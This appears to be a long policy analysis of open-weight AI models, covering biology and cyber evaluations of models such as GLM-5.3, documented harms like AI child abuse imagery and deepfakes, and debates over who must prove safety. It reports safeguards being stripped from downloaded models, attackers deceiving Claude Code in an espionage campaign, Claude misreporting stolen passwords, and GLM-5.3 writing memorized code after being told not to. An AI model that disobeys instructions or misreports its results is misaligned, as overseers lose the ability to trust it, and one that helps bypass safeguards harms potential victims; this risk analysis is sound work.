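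Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards hardly hindered the novices, because 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This is weaker evidence than if those novices had said they had no difficulty. The questions they asked also matter, because answering an exam question about virology doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to block something dangerous.

### Why a model can help on paper and not in the laboratory

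The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a gain in knowledge is easier to detect with a written test than with a laboratory trial that counts only finished work. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of people with the internet work out what to do in a laboratory, and that AI raises this to 80%. Suppose also that, in both groups, only one in ten of those who know what to do has the manual skill to do it. Then 6% of the internet group and 8% of the AI group finish the job. The written test would need about 80 people per group to detect the gain, and the laboratory trial would need about 2,550.

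The gap between the groups may also narrow over time, because someone with 39 sessions, unlimited attempts and a search engine can eventually find much of what a model would have supplied on the first day. The AI group's faster progress through the early steps fits this explanation.

Hong and colleagues suggest further reasons. Experts write the questions in biology benchmarks, using the right technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In their trial, the models often gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but made mistakes in the DNA work, and the AI group requested the correct materials no more often than the internet group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because it is easier to copy a movement than to follow a description of it.

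Many participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of the AI group never gave a model a photograph of their work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat novices using the same models. But in the laboratory, people who used AI more were no better at growing cells, so more practice with chatbots might not have changed the result.

Neither trial used open-weight models, but the results now apply to them. CAISI judged the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to be similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025. Anyone can therefore download a model that is probably more capable overall than those the participants used. But CAISI did not measure how well GLM-5.2 could help with laboratory work, and a trial of mid-2025 models cannot show how much models from late 2026 would help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as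 a worst case.

### How many months behind are open-weight models?

In computer security, testers usually measure what a model can do by itself. They then compare open and closed models by capability lag, which is how long an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's level of ability. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put this lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

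The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. A technical person with little security experience could do 18 of them, while eight required an expert with at least ten years of security experience. Each model got five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

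The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack required 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models even then. The 4-to-7-month range therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro.

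Open-weight models were also cheaper to run:

| Model | One full run on the network | Each short task that both models in a pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The task cost comparisons are between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, and between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They use the developers' advertised prices, but an attacker who ran a downloaded model on rented or stolen computers would have different costs.

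CAISI reached a similar estimate by another route. It combined the results of several cyber benchmarks with a method from school testing, in which each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties by fitting all the results at once, which allowed it to compare models that had not taken all the same tests. GLM-5.2 came out level with Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. The method assumes that one number can describe a model's skill at hacking. The UK results cast some doubt on that assumption, because GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 on short tasks but not on a long attack.

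Open-weight models can also be much less capable than closed ones even when the lag between them is short. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made one of the largest jumps in ability the UK institute had seen. On ExploitBench, the benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks, CAISI scored it at 57.2% and GLM-5.2, released two months later, at 21.4%. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview scored 65.6% and GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%. Mythos Preview's filters were off in both tests. The UK institute warned in July that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump.

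### GLM-5.3 makes most of the jump

In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and held back the weights for two weeks for safety testing. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had deliberately trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Z.ai achieved this purely by training GLM-5.2 further, without building a new base model.

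OpenAI's study of gpt-oss found that extra training barely improved the model's hacking, but GLM-5.3 shows that more training of the right kind can more than double a model's score. Other groups with enough money and skill could try the same with any weights they can download, so a model's abilities at release are not an upper limit on what it can later do.

Three organisations have published ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3 and earlier models. The benchmark tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A program runs each attack and checks which of 16 increasingly serious things the attack can do, and the score is the share of these achieved. The figures from Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, come from 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report that also gives CAISI's score for GLM-5.3.

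| Model | Weights | CAISI | Japan's institute | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% | 21.0% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | Not reported | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | About 61% | 52.1% | 54.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% | 32.6% | Not reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Not reported | Not reported | 76.5% |
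| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | Not reported | Not reported | 78.0% |

CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is the highest partly because CAISI counted the best of three tries at each flaw, while Japan's institute allowed only one. But all three organisations found that GLM-5.3 scored at least twice as high as GLM-5.2. It was also far ahead of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that CAISI had found to be better than GLM-5.2 weeks earlier. By the standard of marginal risk, GLM-5.3 was a large step beyond the models people could already download.

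The change is just as clear for the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses. In July, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable closed models, without their safeguards, averaged 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took this result as a sign that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat. Japan's institute later found that GLM-5.3 achieved it on seven flaws, which raised the best result for an open-weight model above zero but was still well behind the best closed models.

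### Anthropic's study and its commercial interest

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 in September. Fasano and colleagues report that the model built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12%), compared with 56 (14%) for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily produce a gap of six successes. If all the attempts were independent, the true difference could range from 3 percentage points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 in Mythos Preview's, and the range would be wider if many attempts targeted the same flaws.

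Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Fasano and colleagues argue that attackers now have a comparable tool whose safeguards are easy to bypass. They conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious people can do, though they acknowledge that it can also help defenders.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other sources support Anthropic's main finding about GLM-5.3's ability. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that CAISI's parent agency also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI, but Z.ai's own scores are consistent with the agency's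 assessment, and Z.ai thought the model risky enough to delay it.

The conclusion about malicious people is a judgement, because none of these tests measured how many criminals would switch to GLM-5.3 or how much more damage they would do with it than with their existing tools.

### How a wrong setting hid the ability

Japan's institute nearly reported the opposite result, because GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16 in the institute's first run, below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 flaws. According to 日本時事新聞, the institute then changed three settings, which mostly concerned how the test software handled the model's earlier reasoning. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37.

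A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, especially for an open-weight model, whose users can adjust the settings for as long as they like. The second run of GLM-5.3 cost about $679, or less than $17 per flaw, so an attacker could easily afford to experiment. Four weeks earlier, the institute had concluded from its tests of GLM-5.2 that the spread of advanced attack skills to open-weight models was limited. That conclusion was reasonable given the results at the time, but it was out of date almost immediately because Z.ai had already announced GLM-5.3.

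High scores may also overstate a model's ability to attack real systems. Japan's institute points out that the benchmark runs one part of a browser on its own. A real browser has further protections, so a successful attack in the test would not necessarily let anyone take over a computer. The flaws are also public, so the model may have seen explanations of them, or finished attacks, during training.

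*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports direct evidence that GLM-5.3 relies on memorized code. The security company Irregular hid flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Memorized code had helped in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. When Irregular told it not to write out memorized code, the model repeatedly did so anyway. Closed models also use memorized code, so this is a general problem for tests built on public software.

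The possibility that a model remembered an attack instead of working it out is a serious problem when judging whether it can discover new flaws. It matters less for attacks on systems whose owners have not installed the latest fixes, because a remembered attack can still work on them.

### Longer attacks

Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Each had several stages, so the model had to choose a route, recover from failures and use what it had gained in the next stage. It completed three at least once and refused none. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, but AsiaOne notes that the tests were not identical.

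Three out of 13 is a rough measurement. If the scenarios were a random sample of similar attacks, GLM-5.3 might be able to complete anywhere from 5% to 54% of such attacks. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3. Together with the UK results, this gap suggests that open-weight models are further behind in long attacks than in short tasks, although it is not a measured lag.

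### Simulated networks and real ones

The networks in the UK tests had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Experts had built flaws into the networks, and each attack started at the point where an intruder first gets in. Success under these conditions shows that a model can plan and carry out a long series of steps unaided, but the tests don't measure how often it would finish before somebody noticed.

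The chance of being noticed adds up over a long attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping an intruder at each of 32 steps. Even a model that never makes a technical mistake then gets through only

0.95^32 = 0.19

or 19% of the time. If the chance at each step is only 1%, it gets through 72% of the time. A test without defenders gives the same perfect score in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a well-guarded company from a careless one.

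The tests can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. The UK AI Security Institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its set-up for them. It also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. In the second case, a moderately skilled criminal could redirect it.

Attackers can also choose their targets and try many of them, so a low success rate is not very reassuring when attempts are cheap. If a run costs $46, as the institute estimated for GLM-5.2, and only 1 in 100 succeeds, an attacker who tries 1,000 companies would break into about ten for $46,000. But the roughly 990 failed attacks would give defenders plenty of chances to recognise the method and warn each other.

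OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, which shows that AI can breach real systems. But those were closed models with reduced refusals, and one break-in is not enough to estimate a success rate for open-weight models.

The cyber tests also lack a control group doing the same work without the model, which is what made the biology trials informative. Researchers could fairly easily run a trial that randomly gives people with modest hacking skills either an open-weight model or only the usual tools, then has them attack a simulated network defended by real people. This would put nobody outside the simulation at risk, and it would measure how much the model improves people's results (uplift) rather than how well the model performs alone.

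## What harms and benefits of open models have been observed?

The best-documented harm from open models is their use to make sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent. Offenders say they prefer downloadable image models, and researchers have found tens of thousands of versions adapted to imitate real people. There is much less evidence of open models being used in cyberattacks, and the most serious cases in which investigators named a model involved closed ones. Open models have also made AI cheaper and made a great deal of research possible. These harms and benefits are so different, and so unevenly recorded, that nobody can yet calculate their net effect.

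### Sexual images of children

The main figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed. In *Harm without limits* (2026), it reports finding 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. These included 3,443 videos, up from 13 in 2024. The IWF put 65% of the AI videos in its most severe category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

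The rise in videos is probably real, but its exact size means little because the starting figure was tiny. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, from the IWF, also notes that the count depends partly on where the IWF's analysts look and what the public reports to them.

The number of still images also rose in 2026. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI images in the first half of the year, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives a slightly higher total of 4,586 AI images for 2025, which was still only about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images it recorded that year.

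Children are also reporting more faked images. A British service that helps under-18s remove sexual images of themselves received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of the suspected fakes may have been made with ordinary photo editing, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

These figures don't show how many images came from open models, because the IWF doesn't record that. It says only that the spread of open video models in 2025 may have contributed to the rise in videos. Offenders' conversations with each other are better evidence. IWF analysts have seen them advise against using models that run on a company's servers, for fear that the company could keep records and identify them. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use such models. The IWF concludes that open-source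 systems "remain the tool of choice" for this crime. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, its analysts found 202 custom models, some of which imitated known victims of abuse.

This is unusually direct evidence for the first claim, that open release adds to the risk of serious harm. These offenders complain about the host's monitoring, which suggests that it deters them more than anything the model learned in training. But the analysts watched communities that care a lot about anonymity. People who make such images with an app on the ordinary web may be less careful, and the app may run on either an open or a closed model.

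Closed models can also produce sexual images on a huge scale if the host's safeguards are weak. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample and used a broader definition than the Internet Watch Foundation, which counts only illegal images, so the two groups' figures aren't comparable.

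The IWF's count is also too low by an unknown amount, because offenders can run a downloaded model offline and exchange the results over encrypted networks, where the IWF can't see them. The count therefore misses more of the harm done with open models than of the harm done with closed ones.

### Sexual images of adults

Researchers can trace some of the tools for making deepfakes of adults directly to open weights. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, found nearly 35,000 image models on public sites that people had adapted to imitate a particular person. Adapting a model this way requires access to its weights. Users had downloaded the adapted models almost 15 million times since late 2022, and about 96% of the models imitated women.

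However, downloads are a poor measure of harm. Someone who downloads a model may never use it or may make thousands of images with it, and not every image is sexual. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) notes that systematic data on the scale of the harm are also scarce.

The IWF reports that in 2024, people in South Korea used the messaging service Telegram to share thousands of fake sexual images from more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions. More than 80% of the people arrested were teenagers. Few of them are likely to have had much technical skill, so they probably relied on tools that others had made and shared. The IWF doesn't say which models those tools used.

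Kapoor and colleagues judged in early 2024 that open models added considerably to this harm, and later evidence supports that view. No one can yet say whether open models account for most of the images or a small share.

### Cyberattacks with open models

In computer security, investigators have publicly identified an open model in only a few cases. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported an attack that used malicious software called LameHug against Ukrainian government officials. The software used Qwen 2.5 Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write commands for the computers it infected. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group.

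This is a real attack with an open model, but it provides little evidence about the risk of publishing weights. The attackers used Qwen through Hugging Face's online service, where the host could have blocked them, rather than running it themselves. The commands were also simple enough for any competent programmer to write in advance, so the model probably added very little.

A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, which it described as the first ransomware powered by AI. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. PromptLock ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on a local computer, which is much closer to what critics of open release fear. But no criminal had used it. Researchers at New York University later explained that they had written it as a laboratory experiment.

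Investigators could identify the model in both cases because the malicious software contained instructions for contacting it. An attacker who uses a model beforehand to find a flaw or write the software leaves no such trace. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how attackers use open models.

An August 2026 report described an attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents. Many open-source agent programs can run either open or closed models, so the attackers may not have relied on downloadable weights. Even if they did, the weights added risk only to the extent that the attackers could not have done the same with a closed model or ordinary hacking tools.

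### Cyberattacks with closed models

The best-known attack with a closed model is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic said a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The attackers misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimated Claude did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting that it had obtained passwords that didn't work.

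A few months earlier, Anthropic had reported that a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money from them. Both cases show that safety training and a host's filters can fail against real attackers. Afterwards, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, warned victims and told the authorities. Z.ai could not have done any of this if the attackers had been running a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3. A ban doesn't necessarily end an attack, though, since attackers can open new accounts or switch to an open model.

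Anthropic knew about these attacks because it could read the conversations. This makes it hard to compare the number of known attacks with open and closed models. If A is the number of attacks with each kind of model and q is the chance that the public learns which model the attackers used, then

known open cases / known closed cases = (A_open × q_open) / (A_closed × q_closed)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with open ones, and that the public learns of the model's role in 30% of the closed cases and 3% of the open ones. People would know of 30 attacks with closed models and 3 with open ones. They might conclude that closed models were ten times as dangerous, even though attackers had used both equally often.

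Even with this bias, attacks with open models could be rare, for example because attackers prefer the most capable models and can get round their safeguards. We can't tell from the known cases whether there are few such attacks or many that stay hidden.

### Lambert's argument about GLM-5.3

In October 2026 Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped build several open models, argued that people had exaggerated the danger of open weights. *GLM-5.3 riesgo cibernético* (Blanco, 2026) dates his post to October 6. Lambert quotes the main passage and re-examines it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026).

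When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. According to Lambert, GLM-5.3 has since reached the same level of ability, and its weights had been public for more than a month with little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if someone had accidentally released the Mythos weights in April. In Lambert's view, the release would have led to more attacks, but by speeding up an existing trend rather than suddenly changing the level of risk. Lambert also pointed out that closed models had caused most of the publicly documented attacks, though differences in record-keeping between open and closed models may partly explain this.

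Lambert has a professional interest in open models, but the claim is useful because events could contradict it. The quiet month is fairly good evidence against the most dramatic predictions. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 to shut down hospitals or power grids in many countries, people would have noticed, even if investigators could not identify the model.

It is much weaker evidence against a moderate rise in serious attacks. For the public to link an attack to GLM-5.3 within a month, the victim has to discover it, investigators have to identify the model, and someone has to publish the result. If these steps have chances of 30%, 20% and 50%, the chance of all three is

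0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03

or 3%. These figures are invented, but they show how little a month of silence may prove. If there were k serious attacks and each had an independent 3% chance of public attribution, the chance of hearing about none of them is 0.97^k. For 10 attacks it is 74%, so silence is what we should expect. For 100 attacks it is about 5%, so silence would be decent evidence that there were fewer.

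A month is also short compared with earlier cases. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it in mid-November, even though it had complete logs of the attackers' requests to Claude. Investigators have no such logs for GLM-5.3. They may also not be looking for the original model, because several developers published copies with the refusals removed within days of its release, according to Blanco.

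Defenders' preparation also weakens the conclusion about April. Between April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights, selected defenders were using Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software, so attackers who downloaded GLM-5.3 in September faced defenders with months of preparation. If criminals had obtained Mythos in April, they would have had it before most of that work was done. Little harm in September could therefore mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the defenders' head start limited the harm.

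Some of the people Lambert criticises made weaker predictions than Wiblin did. Anthropic wrote in April that the consequences "could be severe" once such abilities spread, but gave no date, so one quiet month doesn't contradict it. Lambert replies that how the public and the government understood such warnings is what matters. That is a fair criticism of how people communicated the risk, but it isn't evidence about the size of the risk.

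### "Black October"

Within weeks of the original post, software companies disclosed so many critical flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". On October 30, Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being "nervous about it". Lambert also accepted that "fine" was too vague for a period in which companies would have to spend heavily to change how they maintain their software.

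The worst known disclosure was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that a large share of websites use. The Next Web reported that security researchers found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) described successful attacks on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but no mass attacks by October 26. PHP2Shell is therefore evidence that AI is finding serious flaws faster, but it doesn't show that open weights were responsible.

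Lambert also mentions the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which paused withdrawals at the end of October after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. He considers this a poor indicator because large thefts were common in the industry long before these models existed. None of this evidence connects GLM-5.3 to a serious attack, but it makes it harder to defend the claim that "little has changed" in computer security in general.

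Open models could still make such disclosures more dangerous. Once a company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Blanco reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built a working attack on one publicly known flaw for $20.40. The research group Epoch AI also used the model to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Lambert accepts that this could have serious consequences but notes that a real attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. Both cases show what the model can do, and neither had a victim.

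Joshua Saxe, formerly of Meta, predicts in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers will start to automate their work with AI agents, probably in 2026. Saxe doesn't think anyone can reverse the spread of these agents, and wants defenders to adopt them as widely as possible. Lambert thinks open models help to balance attack and defence. Both expect defenders to need the same tools as attackers, though they disagree about how urgent the danger is.

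### Lower prices

The best-measured benefit of open models is lower cost. Nagle and Yue, in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), studied prices and usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models through one account. Open models cost 87% less than closed models on average, and at release they typically reached about 90% of closed models' performance. Customers still used closed models about 80% of the time.

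These figures give a rough idea of how much customers had already saved. If the average closed model costs 1 unit per token, open models cost 0.13. With 80% of tokens from closed models and 20% from open ones, the average cost is

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.13 = 0.826

which is about 17% less than if all the tokens had come from closed models. This is probably too high for the direct saving, because some customers would have bought fewer tokens or chosen a cheap closed model. But it leaves out any price cuts that closed developers made because they had to compete with open models.

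Nagle and Yue's best-known figure is a prediction that customers worldwide could save about $25 billion a year by switching from closed models to open ones that are cheaper and at least as good. But customers may have had good reasons not to switch, such as reliability, support or a distrust of Chinese developers.

Comparing prices per token can also be misleading, because some models use more tokens to do the same work. *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, a review on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, calls GLM-5.2 "very token hungry" and relatively expensive for an open model, though cheaper than the big closed ones. If an open model costs 87% less per token but needs twice as many tokens, it still saves 74%. The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests compared the cost of whole tasks instead, and the open models were cheaper there too, which benefits attackers as well as other users.

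Some licences also limit who can use the weights freely. According to Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), companies that sell access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million, and GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review for companies with revenue above $10 billion.

### Research and private use

Safety researchers benefit from open weights because many experiments require them to change a model or look inside it. Plaut, Fraser and colleagues, and Hossain and colleagues had to alter open models to study how well safety training holds up. No company offers outsiders this kind of access to its best closed models. Some questions require more than the weights. O'Brien and colleagues had to control all the training data to test filtering, so they trained their own models and then released them for others to study.

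These studies show that researchers use open weights, but the number of studies doesn't measure the benefit. Some could have been done without public release, because a developer could let approved researchers work with the weights on its own servers. Others study a problem that open release creates, such as how easily people can remove a downloadable model's safeguards. Those findings would be much less useful if developers didn't release such models. The clearest benefit comes from research that also applies to closed models, such as Plaut's work on whether safety training lasts.

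Running a model privately is also useful for anyone with confidential data. Hugging Face kept its attack records on its own servers when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in, as Shen (2026) described in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*. A hospital or law firm could do the same with patient or client files. This advantage is well documented, but nobody has measured how much useful work would not have happened without it. Customers lose this advantage when they use an open model through somebody else's service, as everyone in Nagle and Yue's data did.

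### Use by defenders

The largest figure for defensive use comes from Z.ai. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the company and its partners used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. They rated more than 1,000 of them medium or high risk. Fixing the flaws would protect a huge number of people, including many who have never used an AI model.

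However, Z.ai and its partners found the flaws before the weights were public, so finding them was a benefit of building GLM-5.3 rather than releasing it. Defenders found about four times as many with Mythos Preview, whose weights Anthropic never published. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, according to Axios, but it could have done that with a closed model.

To measure the benefit of release, researchers would have to count the flaws that people found and fixed with downloaded copies but would not have found with a closed model. Defenders who can't get access to the best closed models, or whose requests those models refuse, probably gain the most. Hugging Face is the best-known example, but it is only one company.

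Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models narrow the gap between attackers and defenders by giving defenders the same class of tools. This is plausible if attackers would have the tools anyway. If release gives both sides something new, the effect on the gap depends on which side uses it faster, and no study has measured that.

### Benefits that are still predictions

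Supporters often say that the greatest benefit of open models is political. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, calls preventing concentrated power the clearest argument for them, according to Newsroom America's report on the GLM-5.3 dispute (2026). The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that restricting access gives a few Silicon Valley companies more power over AI. It also warns that governments will neglect to strengthen computer systems if they focus on keeping models away from attackers.

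Users' independence from the developer could matter more than any saving on price. If a single company controlled the only powerful models, it could raise prices, shut out critics or decide what hundreds of millions of people may ask. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer decides later.

Nobody has yet measured how much open weights spread power, and the available signs are mixed. Customers on OpenRouter still used closed models for most of their work. Lambert lists four important open-weight models released in 2026, all from two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. Few organisations can afford the computers to train such models, or even to run the largest ones at scale. Open release gives users more choice, but not necessarily more influence over how the technology develops.

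### Why the harms and benefits can't be added up

The table lists some of the best figures on each side and how much of each we can attribute to open weights.

| What people recorded | Figure | How much is due to open weights |
|---|---|---|
| AI images of child sexual abuse found by the IWF, first half of 2026 | 6,310 | Some, but the share is unknown |
| Downloads of image models that imitate real people | Almost 15 million | All, but the number of victims is unknown |
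| Serious attacks publicly linked to GLM-5.3, by Lambert's account on October 6 | 0 | Unknown, because most attacks would leave no record of the model |
| Price of open models compared with closed ones | 87% lower | Most, though competition and model size also affect prices |
| Software flaws found with GLM-5.3 before release | 2,436 | None |

Adding up these harms and benefits requires estimating how much of each would have happened without open models, which is very uncertain. For example, the IWF found 8,029 images and videos in 2025, and its evidence doesn't rule out open weights being responsible for 20% of them (about 1,600) or 90% (about 7,200).

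The harms and benefits also have no common unit. An economist could put a price on a stolen file or a cheaper token, but many people would deny that any amount of savings for a company could offset the abuse of a child. The people who benefit are mostly not the people harmed, so a net benefit would not make the victims better off.

The record of observed harms and benefits also leaves out what each side considers most important. It doesn't include the small risk of a catastrophic attack, or the chance that open models might prevent a monopoly.

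Adding up the harms and benefits of all open models would lump together very different systems. Most of the recorded sexual images come from image generators, while most of the savings come from language models. Whether to release an image model that people can easily adapt for abuse is therefore a separate question from whether to release a language model that makes programming help cheaper and can't make pictures.

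## Who has to prove what before weights are released?

Opponents of restrictions want evidence that open release adds to harm, while supporters of caution want evidence that a release is safe. Nobody can yet supply either for the most capable models, so much depends on the default. In the United States and Europe, developers may usually publish. The law mostly requires the largest developers to assess their models' risks themselves and disclose what they are doing about them.

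### Evidence before restrictions

Ben Brooks, who used to lead public policy at Stability AI, a publisher of open image models, makes the most direct case for openness. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) argues that regulators should permit powerful open models by default and restrict a model only if it poses an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. He points out that people wouldn't accept limits on speech or electricity without "specific and compelling evidence of harm".

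The argument is partly about fairness, because a closed developer controls its model and can comply with licensing or liability rules fairly easily, while an open developer has to answer for what strangers do with a copy. Brooks also notes that other people can stop an attack, such as a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The essay says that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That claim was defensible in August 2025, but it is hard to defend for hacking now that several organisations have tested GLM-5.3.

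In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 235 signatories by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined, although both offer mostly closed models, and that Anthropic did not. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers lose control of them after release. But they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", and they object to the assumption that closed systems are safer.

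Demonstrated harm is a reasonable standard for something like scams, which build up gradually and which banks and the police can limit afterwards. It works badly for a rare catastrophe, because by the time investigators have linked one to a model, nobody can withdraw the weights. The signatories also claim that openness may be one of the most important routes to safety because more people can find and fix problems. They support this with an analogy to open-source software and cite no studies, but if restrictions need evidence, this claim does too.

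Another argument for openness is that developers haven't published proof that safety training does more good than harm, though its loss is a standard objection to publishing weights. Closed developers are in the best position to test this, so it seems unfair for them to treat that loss as an obvious drawback of their rivals' releases.

Safety training has not been shown to do more good than harm, but it may still do so. Even training with no net benefit might stop a rare attack, and a host's filters and account bans may justify keeping weights closed regardless of the training. The lack of proof is a stronger argument against a law that would force open developers to train their models to refuse more requests, because the refusals would burden ordinary users and attackers could remove them.

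### Evidence before release

Supporters of caution point out that nobody can undo a release. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that developers should publish a powerful model's weights only with "credible evidence that risks can be effectively mitigated". They warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. They are right about models with new abilities, since a clean record for weak models is little evidence that strong ones are safe. But when a model has been public for years, a clean record is at least some evidence of its safety.

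This standard would be very hard to meet. Hossain and colleagues undid the refusals of all 21 open-weight models they tested, so a developer could hardly offer refusals as evidence of effective mitigation. The developer would instead have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that society can cope with it. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers with lighter requirements for less dangerous models, but their rule could amount to a ban on releasing models with strong hacking skills.

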